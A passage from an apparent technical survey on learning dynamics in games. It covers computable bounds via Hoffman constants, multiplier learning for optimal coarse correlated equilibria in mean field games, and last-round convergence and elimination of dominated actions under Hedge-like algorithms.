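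Computing Hoffman's constant is also difficult. Peña and colleagues express it as a maximum over subsets of the inequalities, and the number of subsets can grow exponentially. Peña (2023) notes in *An easily computable upper bound on the Hoffman constant* that the constant for general right-hand sides is NP-hard even to approximate. But if all the right-hand sides are zero, an upper bound can be found by solving only two linear programmes, two quadratic programmes and one other convex programme, and computing a singular value.

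The CCE conditions have this form, except that the probabilities must also add up to one. We can drop that requirement, apply Peña's bound, and rescale the nearest solution so that its entries add up to one. Rescaling at most doubles the sum of absolute differences, so the method gives a computable H. The computation involves every action profile, so it suits small games.

All of this assumes someone knows the payoffs. Wang and colleagues prove that if players can only sample them, even deciding whether one action survives the repeated deletion of dominated actions can require on the order of $A^{N-1}/\Delta^2$ samples, for N players with A actions each.

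### Learning the multipliers

An algorithm can also adjust the multipliers as it runs. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026) do this in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* for games with infinitely many small players, each of whom responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour. A moderator recommends strategies to the players and wants the CCE that minimises the moderator's own cost. Campi and colleagues place a single multiplier λ on the external regret of following the recommendations.

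The algorithm runs for N iterations. In each one, the moderator chooses the distribution of recommendations that minimises the cost plus λ times the regret, with a penalty for moving far from the previous distribution. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big\{0,\ \lambda+\frac{\text{regret}}{\sqrt N}\Big\},$$

so it rises as long as players would gain by deviating. The averages over all iterations approach a saddle point, where neither the recommendations nor λ can improve, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. If $\hat\lambda$ is the multiplier at the saddle point, then for every distribution of recommendations, whether or not it is a CCE,

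$$\text{cost}\ \ge\ \text{lowest cost in any CCE}-\hat\lambda\cdot\text{regret}.$$

This is a certificate with constant $\hat\lambda$. Any other λ ≥ 0 also gives a valid bound, but computing its γ requires minimising, over all distributions, the cost plus λ times the regret.

The moderator's program learns λ, and the players do not need to know it. The proof assumes that the best deviation is always unique, that the behaviour of others does not affect how a player's state moves, and that some distribution gives strictly negative regret. This last assumption limits the size of the multiplier, as in Chicken. Campi and colleagues tested a version with neural networks on a model of flocking and on a game in which countries reduce emissions.

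### Averages and the last round

A certificate bounds an average over T rounds, so the bad rounds can fall anywhere. In the two-by-two game, the bound after a million rounds of Hedge allows about 8,300 rounds away from (U, L), and these could be the last 8,300.

Constant regret gives more. Suppose that γ = 0, c is non-negative, and player i's regret stays below a fixed number $K_i$ for all T. Writing $\Lambda_i$ for the sum of player i's multipliers and $c(x^t)$ for the expected value of c in round t, we get

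$$\sum_{t=1}^T c(x^t)\ \le\ \sum_i\Lambda_iK_i\quad\text{for every }T.$$

The terms $c(x^t)$ are non-negative and have a bounded sum, so they tend to zero as t grows. The certificate does not bound how long this takes. In the chain, the 40 million rounds that the bound allows could be spread over trillions of rounds.

When γ is positive, the average can settle while the players keep changing their strategies, as in matching pennies. Ahunbay and colleagues cite work showing that gradient ascent, Hedge and related rules can cycle or behave chaotically, so that tiny differences between starting strategies grow until later rounds are unpredictable in practice. Topological results also show that in some games no dynamics in a broad class converge to Nash equilibria from every starting point. Certificates remain valid on chaotic paths because they depend only on the players' regret.

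Results about the last round usually need stronger assumptions. The rates that Bichler and colleagues prove for first-price auctions hold at every moment, but only if all bidders use the same strategy. The rates can also be slow. With 12 bidders, halving the bound on the largest deviation takes about 1,000 times as long. The result covers starting strategies in which many values share the same bid. On a fixed grid, the strategies also converge when the gradients contain random errors.

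For finite games in general, Wu and colleagues propose a variant of Hedge that gives less weight to older payoffs. At round t, the payoffs from round s have weight $(s/t)^\beta$. Each player needs to see only noisy values of their own payoffs. If everyone uses this variant, each new stage of deletion multiplies the number of rounds needed by about $(1+8/\Delta)^{1/(1+\beta)}$. When β is the number of stages, the product of these factors stays below 1 + 8/Δ, so the total number of rounds is polynomial. After that many rounds, every iteratively dominated action has a small probability in the current round, not just on average.

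Wang and colleagues point out that this algorithm has no regret guarantee, so certificates do not apply to it. In their method, every player first repeatedly chooses the best response to the current profile. Each repetition gives a profile that survives one more stage of deletion, and in the chain ten repetitions are enough for ten players. The players then run versions of Hedge that keep them close to the surviving actions, which produces an ε-CCE or ε-CE with almost no dominated play. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/Δ.
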